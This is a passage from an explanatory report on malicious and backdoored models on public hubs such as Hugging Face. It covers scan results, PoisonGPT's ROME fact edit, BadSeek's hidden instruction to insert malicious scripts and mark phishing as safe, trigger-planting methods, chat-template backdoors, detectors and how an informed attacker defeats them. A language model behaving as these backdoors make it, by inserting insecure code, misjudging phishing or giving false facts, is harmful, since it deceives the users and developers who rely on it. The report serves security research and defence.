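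The paper charts the kinds of payload by month but doesn't state how many of the 91 were tests. A later experiment gives some idea. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* reports the results of running 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues had published, some of which probably also appear among the 91. Sixteen only printed text on the screen, and four wrote a harmless file with a name like "YOUAREHACKED.txt". Four had mistakes in their code or needed a file that wasn't there. One had no payload. After the researchers installed some missing software, 52 of the 84 did something that their tool counted as malicious. The tool counts starting another program as malicious, whatever that program does.

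Zhao and colleagues also found that malicious uploads became more common over time, with the highest shares in the first half of 2024. The increase may be real, but their July 2024 search could only find files that were still online, and the hub had already blocked some older ones, such as star23's baller8.

### Scans that ran the models

Another approach is to load a model on an isolated machine and watch what it does. Casey and colleagues did this with 12,973 models in 2024. They recorded the functions each file called and the requests it made to the operating system, and looked for suspicious behavior such as opening a network connection or starting a program.

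Their tool flagged 86 files, and they judged 14 of them malicious after reading the records. Nine were the reverse shells that look like star23's. Three opened a web browser, and two of these contained the comment "just to be extra sneaky, let's clean up". One listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!". The other 72 were false alarms, because those files only opened and closed a connection to the machine they were already on. To check for missed cases, the team examined 383 random models by hand and found nothing malicious. But at a rate of 14 in 12,973, a sample that small would most likely contain none.

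In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), researchers loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face. Their tool flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all 23 were malicious. The malicious behavior ranged from running system commands to opening reverse shells. The researchers left out files larger than about 16 gigabytes and models that needed extra software, and they monitored only the loading step.

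The largest scan of 2026, reported in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, also ran each model after loading it. The paper introduces ModelShield, a tool that gives each model suitable input, such as a random image for an image model or made-up text for a text model. ModelShield labels every request to the operating system with the model operation that caused it, because PyTorch makes thousands of requests that have nothing to do with the model's author. It raises an alarm only when the model's own requests match a known harmful sequence, such as the steps that open a reverse shell.

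The team scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. That is about as many as the hub gained in those six weeks, based on theCUBE Research's figure of roughly 2,500 new models a day. ModelShield found 41 malicious models. The researchers call two of them, cgruzicka/test-lora-weights and the imitation of Qwen2, "real-world malware". Nineteen of the 41 acted only when the model ran, so a tool that watched only the loading step would have missed them.

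The researchers kept scanning until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among another 224,164. They again describe two as real malware. The first, antarge/minilm-finetuned, was disguised as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and started command shells when it loaded. The second, afdafdfsd/aaaadsdf, was disguised as a Llama model, collected passwords and keys from the user's command history and opened a reverse shell. ModelShield detected the second model three hours after the upload, and Hugging Face disabled access after the researchers reported it.

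That makes 146 malicious models in just under five months, or about one a day, and one piece of real malware every five weeks. ModelShield caught the MiniLM imitation within an hour of its upload, but the model had already been downloaded 126 times. Few people could have found a new model from an unknown account that quickly, so automated systems probably made most of the downloads.

The other 142 models are harder to characterise. Most of the first 41 started other programs or ran scripts, and 14 made outside connections, some through Python's ordinary functions for e-mail and file transfer. Scanners often don't list those functions as dangerous, so some of these files may come from people testing what scanners overlook.

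### Most alarms are false

In March 2025 JFrog's scanner joined the others on Hugging Face. For the launch, JFrog (2025) reviewed every model that the hub's pickle scan had labelled "unsafe", and judged more than 96% of the labels to be false alarms. One false alarm was a test file named THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl, where FP stands for false positive.

Many of the false alarms come from the function getattr, which fetches a part of a Python object by name. An attacker can use getattr to get a dangerous function without importing that function openly, but an object-detection model can also use it to fetch its own prediction function. A scanner that checks only for the name "getattr" raises the same alarm for both.

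JFrog was promoting its own scanner, so it had a reason to make existing ones look bad, but independent evidence is consistent with its findings. Zhao and colleagues found that getattr accounted for 3,775 of the 3,853 uses of the main risky functions in the hub's pickle files. They checked what the files did with getattr and found no attack. The ModelShield study ran four scanners on 10,000 models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which only eight were malicious, so nearly 99% of the alarms were false.

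JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models with the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. It warns that users learn to ignore a label that appears so often. It links the problem to Lambda layers, which existing scanners flag without reading the code inside. But Zhao and colleagues counted only 72 uses of Lambda layers on the hub eight months earlier. If that count was right, Lambda layers can't be the whole explanation.

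The company's two examples of threats that other scanners had underrated or missed are less impressive. One, MustEr/vgg16_light, opens the Windows calculator and belongs to the account JFrog had used to upload its own test models. The other, zpbrent/transfo-xl, looks safe but downloads and loads a second, malicious model when loaded. This second example does show a real gap, because a scanner that checks one file at a time won't follow the link.

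Protect AI, whose scanner also runs on Hugging Face, published a much larger figure in 2025. According to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026), the company had examined more than 4 million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. The hub had fewer than 3 million models even in August 2026, so the 4 million must include multiple versions of some models. The 352,000 figure counts alarms, about seven per flagged model. If 96% of the flagged models were false alarms, as in JFrog's analysis, about 2,000 would remain, and many of those would presumably be tests. This is only a rough illustration, because JFrog's percentage applies to a different set of labels.

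### Comparing the rates

The scans that checked their alarms by hand give these rates:

| Scan | What the team checked | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 models, 2024 | 14 | 1 in 930 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 models online in July 2024 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 176,386 datasets online in July 2024 | 9 | 1 in 19,600 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
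| *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* | 105,000 uploads, 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* | 224,164 further models, to 19 August 2026 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

The rates in the table depend heavily on what each team divided by, so the apparent rise between 2024 and 2026 may not reflect a real increase. Almost a fifth of the 705,991 repositories in the Ant Group search contained no model, and excluding them gives a rate of 1 in 6,300. Counting only models in pickle-based formats, and only the malicious files of that kind, gives about 1 in 4,800. That is fairly close to the 1 in 3,400 from the 2026 scan that looked only at PyTorch and Keras.

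The rate of 1 in 930 is the hardest to interpret because Casey and colleagues don't explain how they chose their 12,973 models. Elsewhere in the study they use the 4,023 most-downloaded repositories. Finding nine reverse shells among those repositories would be surprising.

ModelShield caught new uploads early (between one hour and three days after they appeared, in the three cases where the researchers give the time), while the Ant Group search covered only models that were still available. ModelShield also checked more file formats and what models do after loading. Each of these differences would raise the 2026 rate even if uploaders had not changed their behaviour.

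The teams also define "malicious" differently. Casey and colleagues include a file that prints a word. ModelShield excludes files that only print but counts one that runs a command to create an empty file. If we count only the uploads that the ModelShield researchers call real malware, the rate for 2026 is 4 in about 329,000, or about 1 in 82,000.

We can't add up the 2024 counts because several probably include the same files. Zhao and colleagues' 91 include the star23 models. Casey and colleagues' 14 and JFrog's count of about 100 from early 2024 may include them too.

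All of these counts are also likely too low. In the check of 10,000 models, ModelShield found only five of the eight malicious ones. Two of the three it missed crashed before their payload could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing else with it.

Finally, some of the figures come from companies that sell scanners. These companies benefit from high counts of threats on the hub and of mistakes by rival scanners, and JFrog has published both kinds of count. The academic teams have a similar but weaker interest, since a detection tool looks more useful when there is more to detect.

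### Where "hundreds of malicious models" comes from

In May 2026 The Next Web wrote that Hugging Face "has been found to contain hundreds of malicious models", citing two counts. Protect AI's is a count of alarms. JFrog's "more than 100 models" matches the company's count from early 2024, when it told Ars Technica that only 10 were truly malicious. The article presents the 96% figure as an achievement of JFrog's scanner, without pointing out that so many false alarms cast doubt on Protect AI's total.

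The same article covers ClawHub, a registry of add-on skills for the AI agent OpenClaw. The company Koi Security found 341 malicious entries among 2,857 there, about 1 in 8, and traced 335 of them to one coordinated operation. Nobody has found a rate close to this among models, but a reader of the article could easily think the two sites have the same problem.

The Ant Group search and the ModelShield scans covered uploads from different years and together found 237 files that run unwanted code, so "hundreds" is about right. The scans provide evidence of attacks on people for only a small part of these files, though readers of a headline about malware will assume that all of them were attacks.

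Casey and colleagues found that 59% of model files in the 4,023 most-downloaded repositories used a format they considered unsafe. They put their own harmless payload into 10,528 such files and got it to run in 96% of them. This shows that an attacker who could replace those files would have little trouble running malicious code, but it doesn't mean that anybody had tampered with them.

In *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 that could be imitations. Only 10.4% of those, about 160 models, also had suspicious or harmful characteristics. Many of the rest are probably innocent, because people often name a model after the one they adapted. The count also leaves out imitations of models outside the 100 most downloaded.

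### Other hubs

There is much less evidence about other hubs. The ModelShield researchers also scanned 30,000 models from ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese hub, and 10,000 from Kaggle, Google's data-science site, all from the same six weeks in spring 2026. They found nothing malicious in either sample.

The scan found no malicious models on ModelScope, and this is unlikely to be luck. At Hugging Face's rate of 41 in 105,000, it would have found about 12 among the 30,000 ModelScope models. For Kaggle the expected number is about four, so finding none is less conclusive. Real malware appeared in only 2 of the 105,000 Hugging Face models. At that rate, a sample of 30,000 would contain none more than half the time, so we can't tell from the scan whether criminals use ModelScope less than Hugging Face.

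Researchers' tests may account for most of the difference. To test whether a file gets past a hub's scanner, researchers need a hub that has one, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes Hugging Face as the only major hub that integrates scanners. Pradhan and colleagues later found a scanner on OpenCSG as well. A hub without scanners attracts fewer test files, but it also doesn't warn users about real malicious files.

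None of these scans covered OpenCSG or Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own computer and has its own public model library. Ollama mainly uses the GGUF format. Zhao and colleagues considered GGUF safe from code injection in 2024, but JFrog lists it among the formats that let an attacker run code when the model answers a question. Scanning Ollama's library would therefore be worthwhile, even though pickle files are not the concern there.

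### What scans for code leave out

The largest scan of 2026 seems to have missed the clearest attack of its period, the malware spread through Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The researchers were scanning new uploads to Hugging Face in May 2026, when the attack was under way, but that repository isn't among the four they describe as real malware. This is probably because ModelShield loads and runs model files, while the attackers put the malware in a Python script for users to run themselves.

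A payload can also stay dormant during a scan. The ModelShield researchers warn that their tool will miss code that waits for a particular input or time. The tool runs only on Linux, so a file written to attack Windows machines can pass as harmless. Tools that read the code without running it can catch some of these files, but they also raise the false alarms described above.

None of these scans checked whether a model's answers were correct. JFrog says its scanner can find backdoors built into the structure of ONNX models (a common format for moving models between programs), because an extra branch in the calculation is visible in the file. Changing the weights only changes the numbers and adds no branch. A model altered to give false answers about one subject would read the same files and make the same requests to the operating system as the original. ModelShield's made-up input would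 probably not mention that subject, and ModelShield wouldn't check the answer anyway.

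## PoisonGPT and other models with altered weights

In July 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated PoisonGPT, an attack that changes only a model's weights. The company altered a language model to give one false answer about the moon landing and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that differed from the original publisher's by one letter.

### One false answer

*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, begins with an imaginary school that wants a chatbot to teach history. The school chooses GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-weight language model from the open-source research group EleutherAI. A student asks who first set foot on the moon, and the chatbot names Yuri Gagarin, the Soviet cosmonaut who was the first human in space. It then answers another question correctly.

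The two researchers downloaded EleutherAI's model, changed one fact with a published editing method called ROME, and put the edited copy on the hub under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h". To see whether a quality check would detect the change, they ran both versions on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell hateful statements about groups of people from harmless ones. Their accuracy differed by 0.1%, so the copy would pass any reasonable threshold that the original passed.

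People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Mithril's warning on the page said that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but did not mention the false fact. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the downloaders were probably people who knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. He had an interest in playing down the risk, but with so few downloads he may well be right. The 2026 imitation of Qwen2 got more downloads in three days without any publicity.

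Huynh and Hardouin write that Hugging Face disabled the repository because they had publicly admitted the model was malicious. Hugging Face told Vice that intentionally deceptive content breaks its rules. The two explanations are compatible, and neither is evidence that Hugging Face had noticed the false fact on its own. Huynh also said Mithril Security had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload but had not mentioned its plan.

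The edited model remained available on Mithril Security's own account, which Huynh and Hardouin told readers to use instead if they wanted to test it. The account's hub page lists a gpt-j-6B, last updated on 2 July 2023, with nine downloads. PoisonGPT is clearly a demonstration, since its makers signed it and explained its purpose.

### How ROME changes one fact

A model like GPT-J reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector, a list of numbers that every layer adds to. Part of each addition comes from the layer's feed-forward block, where a matrix and a simple filtering function turn the running vector into a longer vector $k$. A second matrix, $W$, then turns $k$ into $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the running vector.

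*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the matrix $W$ as a memory that stores many pairs of keys and values. The key vector $k$ represents the subject the text has just mentioned, and the value $v$ that the memory returns carries something the model learned about that subject.

Their evidence for this view comes from an experiment with 1,000 factual statements and GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran the model normally on a text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring a single internal vector from the normal run, to see which one made the right answer more likely again. Restoring feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the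 last token of the name, raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average. Restoring attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, raised it by only 1.6 points at that token.

If the fact is stored in the weight matrix $W$, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) can change it there. Mithril gave ROME the subject "first man who landed on the moon", the sentence template "The … was" and the new ending "Yuri Gagarin".

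1. Find the key. ROME puts the subject after 50 short random texts, records $k$ at the subject's last token each time, and takes the average. This is $k_*$.
2. Find the new value. ROME searches for a vector $v_*$ that would make the model continue the sentence with "Yuri Gagarin" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the model keeps its general idea of the subject.
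3. Replace $W$ with a matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns $v_*$ when it receives $k_*$.

The replacement is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here $C$ is a table of how strongly each entry of the key, and each pair of entries, occurs in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimate from a sample of Wikipedia. The $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the value the editor wants minus the value the memory returns now, and the denominator is a single number. The change to $W$ is therefore one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which makes it a rank-one matrix.

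Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ confirms that it returns the new value:

$$\hat{W}k_* = Wk_* + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$$

For any other key $k$, the same multiplication gives

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The edit shifts every value in the same direction, and $s(k)$, which equals 1 for $k_*$, sets how far. For a key with $s(k) = 0$, the memory returns exactly what it did before.

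A small example shows why $C$ matters. Suppose keys have two entries, $k_* = (1, 1)$, and ordinary text uses the second entry far more than the first, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 100. The common key $(0, 1)$ then has $s(k) = 0.01/1.01$, so its value moves by about 1% of the full change, while the value of the rare key $(1, 0)$ moves by about 99%. Without $C$, both would move by 50%. ROME therefore ties the new fact to whatever is unusual about the subject's key and leaves the common part almost unchanged. Of all the matrices that return $v_*$ for $k_*$, ROME's matrix changes the values of keys in ordinary text the least, measured by the sum of squared changes.

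Most facts therefore survive, because their keys have little in common with the unusual part of $k_*$. Facts about closely related subjects are at greater risk. Meng and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, the model that Mithril used, by inserting 2,000 false facts one at a time. They counted how often the edited model rated the false answer as more likely than the true one, both for the edited sentence and for rewordings of it. They also counted how often it still rated the true answer as more likely for related subjects, whose facts should not have changed.

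| GPT-J | False answer preferred, edited sentence | False answer preferred, rewordings | True answer preferred, related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| After ordinary training on the false fact | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| After ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary training of a single layer also inserted the false fact, but it corrupted most of the related ones. ROME lowered accuracy on those related facts by about four percentage points.

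The explanation of where facts are stored is less certain than these results. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of language model, cites earlier work showing that the places the noise experiment identifies are not always the best ones to edit. An edit that works is useful to an attacker even if this explanation is wrong.

### What PoisonGPT proved

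The table suggests that an edited model can give the false answer even when the prompt is worded differently from the sentence used in the edit. Mithril's own example is a rewording, since the student asks about the first "person to set foot" on the moon and the edit used "man who landed". But ROME's edits work in one direction only. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. If asked who Neil Armstrong was, the poisoned model would probably still describe him as the first man on the moon, contradicting its answer to the student's question.

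ROME's edits have small side effects. Besides the four-point loss on related facts, the edited model's text reads slightly worse. Fifteen volunteers compared samples from GPT-2 XL after a ROME edit and after a cautious form of ordinary training. They tended to find ROME's text less fluent but more consistent with the inserted fact. Mithril didn't report how its model answered nearby questions, such as who was the second man on the moon. Those answers are the most likely to have changed, because their keys would resemble the edited one.

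The ToxiGen result is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect. The benchmark covers hateful statements, not the moon landing, so it could detect only general damage to the model. A broad test of factual knowledge would hardly do better, because one wrong answer among thousands barely changes the average. Meng and colleagues ran into this problem with a standard set of unrelated facts, on which GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% both before and after editing. They concluded that the test was not sensitive enough to measure damage. Mithril is right that benchmarks can't certify that a model is free of planted errors, but asking this model about the moon landing would have revealed the edit.

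An investigator could also have caught the change more easily by comparing the model with EleutherAI's public original. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) recommends that developers publish checksums, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it, which would make it harder to pass off a modified copy as the original. Comparing the weights would also show what had changed. If Mithril made no other change, the two models differ in one matrix of one layer, and the difference has the rank-one form that ROME produces. Neither method works if the original publisher is the attacker, or if an attacker publishes a new model with no clean version to compare.

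Editing the model did nothing to distribute it. Huynh and Hardouin call impersonation an optional step and say that defending against it is not difficult, since it relies on the user's mistake. Huynh told Vice it was highly unlikely that people had dropped the "h" by accident. The demonstration showed that someone could cheaply make a convincing altered copy, but not whether anyone would use it. Attackers who later used lookalike names to spread ordinary malware had to find ways to draw visitors to the page.

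Mithril's article advertises the company's own product, AICert, a tool for proving which data and program produced a model. Vice described PoisonGPT as both a proof of concept and a promotional stunt. Hugging Face agreed that the origin of models and data was a key issue, but said Mithril had actually shown how little people know about training data.

### Later demonstrations

The alteration to PoisonGPT changed a fact the model gave, but a criminal or a spy would more likely want to change what a model does, for instance to make it write insecure code for a particular customer. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from early 2025, describes a model of this kind called BadSeek. BadSeek's developer started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model for writing software, and altered only its first layer.

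BadSeek behaves as if its operator had given it an extra instruction. A company that builds a chatbot normally puts a hidden text, the system prompt, before the user's message. The developer wrote pairs of system prompts, one ordinary and one that also ordered the model to include a backdoor, and recorded the first layer's output for the version with the order. He then trained that layer to produce the same output for the ordinary version, so the later layers receive the same signal as if the order were there. When BadSeek writes a web page, it adds a script from the developer's domain, and when it checks whether an email is a phishing attempt, it marks anything from that domain as safe.

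The training used fewer than 100 example prompts and took 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The developer uploaded the weights to Hugging Face under his own account, with BadSeek in the model's name, so this too is a demonstration. He calls the backdoor reliable but gives no success rate or benchmark scores.

BadSeek's developer argues that hardly any defence would work. A plot of the difference between BadSeek's weights and the original's shows nothing a person could interpret, and an attacker could explain the difference as a small improvement or as rounding. Rounding seems a weak excuse for BadSeek, because it would normally change all the layers and here only the first is different. Comparing the weights wouldn't reveal what the change does, but it should make a careful user suspicious. BadSeek also reveals the hidden order if asked for its instructions, although the developer thinks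 an attacker could easily train that away.

Other researchers have worked on planting triggers by editing a model's weights directly, without a training run. Grimes (2025), in *Concept-ROT*, a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, notes that one well-known study trained its backdoors on about 100 million tokens of text, and builds on ROME to avoid such training. The trigger can be a whole topic. Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, says Concept-ROT used themes such as computer science and ancient civilisation.

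Trodet works for the security company Synacktiv, and his article is the first of three about planting a backdoor in a model of 7 to 12 billion weights without retraining it. His example is a model that writes insecure code whenever the word "Synacktiv" appears in a request. ROME needs a stable key for its subject, so an attacker first has to know whether a trigger produces one. Trodet collected the keys inside Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of each trigger. He averaged them in every layer and measured how well the average separated the trigger from the surrounding text.

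The company's name, including misspellings, stood out by the second layer. Polite phrases such as "could you kindly" and references to Harry Potter stood out almost as early. Function names that suggested a remote connection stood out most clearly in the middle layers, presumably because the model has to process more of the code before the meaning is clear. Trodet also repeated Meng and colleagues' noise experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with one example sentence and found the same pattern, which suggests that the method isn't limited to the older models in the original experiment.

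Trodet shows in this article that a trigger can be a tone or a type of function, which a list of forbidden words could not block, but he leaves the editing of the weights to the second part. Newer methods would make that edit more practical than it was for Mithril. He describes MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts in a single operation, and AlphaEdit, which removes from each edit any component that would disturb a protected set of facts.

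Altered weights can also harm the people who adapt a model. *Privacy Backdoors* shows how an attacker could poison a general-purpose model and, after someone trains it further on private data, identify with much higher precision which records that data contained. The victim would see no false answers, and the method worked on both image and text models.

A related attack alters a model's chat template instead of its weights. The template, a short text included in many model files, sets how software arranges a conversation before the model reads it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that researchers put malicious instructions into such templates and uploaded several of the altered models to Hugging Face. The hub finished scanning one of them, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, and raised no warning. The researchers later removed the models. An attacker who can get the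 same result by editing a template has less reason to alter weights, although a template is much easier for a defender to read.

### Whether anyone has found a hostile one

There is no publicly confirmed case of a hostile actor planting a weight-level backdoor in a model on a public hub. Writers who want a real example tend to cite one from another category. Trodet says the idea of a dormant altered model isn't far-fetched, but his evidence is a set of Hugging Face models that opened a reverse shell through a pickle file. One reader commented under the BadSeek post that open models "definitely" contain planted triggers and cited work by the AI company Anthropic, which had planted the backdoors itself to study them.

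Few people have searched public models for altered weights, and their searches have covered very few models. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 49 language models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month. It looked for triggers that consist of a style or a sentence structure, because a search for suspicious words would miss them.

CLIBE tests text classifiers for backdoors by slightly changing a model's weights until it puts a few sample texts into the wrong category. It then checks whether the altered model also misplaces many other texts in the same way. The change should affect little beyond the samples in a normal model, but in a backdoored one it tends to activate the hidden behaviour, which then dominates the model's answers. CLIBE gives each model a score, and a low score is suspicious.

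CLIBE flagged three of the 49 models, which Zeng and colleagues then tested with texts that contained typical triggers. Two made hardly any mistakes. Two false alarms among 49 is what one would expect, because the tool had wrongly flagged about 4% and 5% of clean models in two of their laboratory tests. The third, a filter for toxic comments, misclassified 96% of the samples in which a language model had extended the original text. It had more than 190,000 downloads in the month before the researchers checked in April 2024.

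This is the closest thing to a weight-level backdoor in the wild, but Zeng and colleagues present the backdoor as a hypothesis and name no culprit or motive. A filter could acquire the same weakness by accident, for example if the smooth, repetitive text that language models produce was rarely abusive in its training data. Hugging Face thanked the researchers and recommended that they discuss the model on its forum. Nobody has shown that the flaw was planted, but if it was, it reached far more systems than PoisonGPT did.

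Accidental triggers had complicated an earlier search. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) tested 200 image models from the Caffe Model Zoo, an older public collection, half for guessing a person's age and half for guessing gender. It judged three likely to contain a backdoor, "naturally or manually". A natural backdoor is a pattern that happens to make the model fail as a planted trigger would. Tests on the model's answers alone can't easily distinguish natural backdoors from planted ones, so an investigator would need the training records or an admission of tampering.

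Detectors also raise false alarms. *SecurityNet* (2023) ran a well-known detector, Neural Cleanse, on public image models that the researchers assumed to be clean. The detector flagged 20.9% of the models trained on one standard image dataset and 13.7% of those trained on another. The researchers checked the supposed triggers by hand and confirmed that they were not real.

### What detectors find in the laboratory

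In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for open language models that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the three signs the scanner relies on. A backdoored model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the request. It tends to repeat fragments of the examples used to plant the backdoor, and these often include the trigger. The backdoor also often reacts to incomplete versions of the trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the research paper behind the scanner, reports that a model can often be made to leak a full planted example, including the request and the malicious answer.

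The scanner collects the text that a model repeats in this way, cuts it into candidate phrases and ranks them by the three signs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed answer, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger from most of six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code, which is harder because the output varies.

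These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. Even a 1% rate would produce around 440 false alarms across the 44,000 or so repositories that account for nearly all downloads on Hugging Face. The test models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and Microsoft had planted the backdoors itself. Its announcement doesn't report any backdoor planted by anyone else.

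Microsoft also says that the scanner may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints, which are hidden responses that can identify a model. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove an attack. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied GAPERON, a family of models with triggers from their initial training that only make the model switch languages. They compared the ten attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) most involved in the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The overlap corresponds to between three and six shared heads. The planted behaviour largely reused parts that the model needs anyway, so an inspector shouldn't expect to find a separate component for it.

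In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defenders can't find a well-made backdoor unless they know what it is for. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" technically has a trigger, and a search for arbitrary triggers would turn up countless harmless ones like this. They trained a few hundred backdoored models to test detection methods. Crude backdoors often left traces, such as a change of up to ten points on a truthfulness benchmark or a general weakness to jailbreaks. The trigger itself was much harder to recover. Their best method found it 42% of the time, and two others never did because they kept finding different phrases that also made the model misbehave.

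The argument seems too strong for Microsoft's results, since its scanner found most fixed triggers without knowing their purpose. It fits subtler backdoors better. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Even when given the malicious behaviour, their tools succeeded only with simple models and failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses test models that would also be hard for a scanner looking for a fixed phrase. One is triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter but not by the topic itself, while another is triggered only by a request that both claims a connection to the federal government and asks for a policy position.

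The same study tests two public Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for censorship of politically sensitive topics. When a developer trains a model to avoid a subject, the result can look much like a topic-based backdoor. Whether this counts as tampering can't be determined from the measurements, because it depends on who did it and what they told users.

Models that write code pose a further difficulty, because an attacker can poison one to produce insecure code without any trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for triggers is useless in such cases. It also reports that BAIT, an earlier scanner that looks for a fixed malicious answer, misses poisoned code models and flags clean ones, because code naturally contains many predictable sequences.

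The most direct approach is to read the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did this with two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The method identified part of the correct trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then considered an attacker who knows the method, keeps the backdoor's training out of part of the network and fills that part with other changes. Against this attacker, the method recovered none of 16 triggers. In eight of the 16 models, the other changes were only random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time.

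## Abandoned model names that anyone could register

When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register its namespace, the part of a model's address before the slash. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, showed that an outsider could sometimes gain control of a model's original address this way. Programs that already contain the address would then fetch the attacker's files. An attacker could reach many more people this way than with an address like PoisonGPT's, which differed from the real one by a single letter that few people would have mistyped.

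### Deleted models and transferred models

The new owner of the name can create a repository with the same name as one of the old models, so that the old address works again but leads to different files. Saraf and Balassiano illustrate this with an invented organisation, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Developers build DentalAI/toothfAIry into diagnostic tools, and later DentalAI deletes its account. An attacker who registers "DentalAI" and uploads his own toothfAIry then supplies the model to every tool that still loads it from that address.

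In this deletion variant, the model is unavailable for a time before the takeover. The hub answers requests for it with a 404 error ("not found"), so any program that needs to download it fails. Most developers who still care about the program will notice and switch to another model. The attacker can reach only those who didn't, such as people running an old tool that nobody maintains, which starts working again after the takeover.

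In the transfer variant, a larger company, Dentalligence, might buy DentalAI, move the models to its own account and then delete the DentalAI account. The hub redirects browser and Python library requests for the old address to the new one. Programs keep working, so developers have no reason to update the address. If somebody then registers "DentalAI" and uploads a model called toothfAIry, the hub stops redirecting and delivers the attacker's files instead. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* points out that this version is less likely to arouse suspicion, because users experience no downtime.

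Redirects haven't always worked. *How to change your username*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes a 2022 case in which an old address still worked in a browser and in Git but failed in the Transformers loading function. Developers fixed a related fault in August 2022. The fix kept users' programs from breaking, but it also removed a sign that the address was out of date.

In both variants, the attacker uses the hub's normal features and, unlike someone breaking into an account, doesn't need the original publisher's password or access token.

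### The tests on Vertex AI and Azure

Vertex AI is Google's cloud service for building and running AI models. Its catalogue, the Model Garden, includes Hugging Face models that customers can deploy in a few steps. A green check mark means Google has verified that a model can be deployed. Saraf and Balassiano looked up each listed model's author on Hugging Face and found that several models still had the check mark although their authors' accounts no longer existed.

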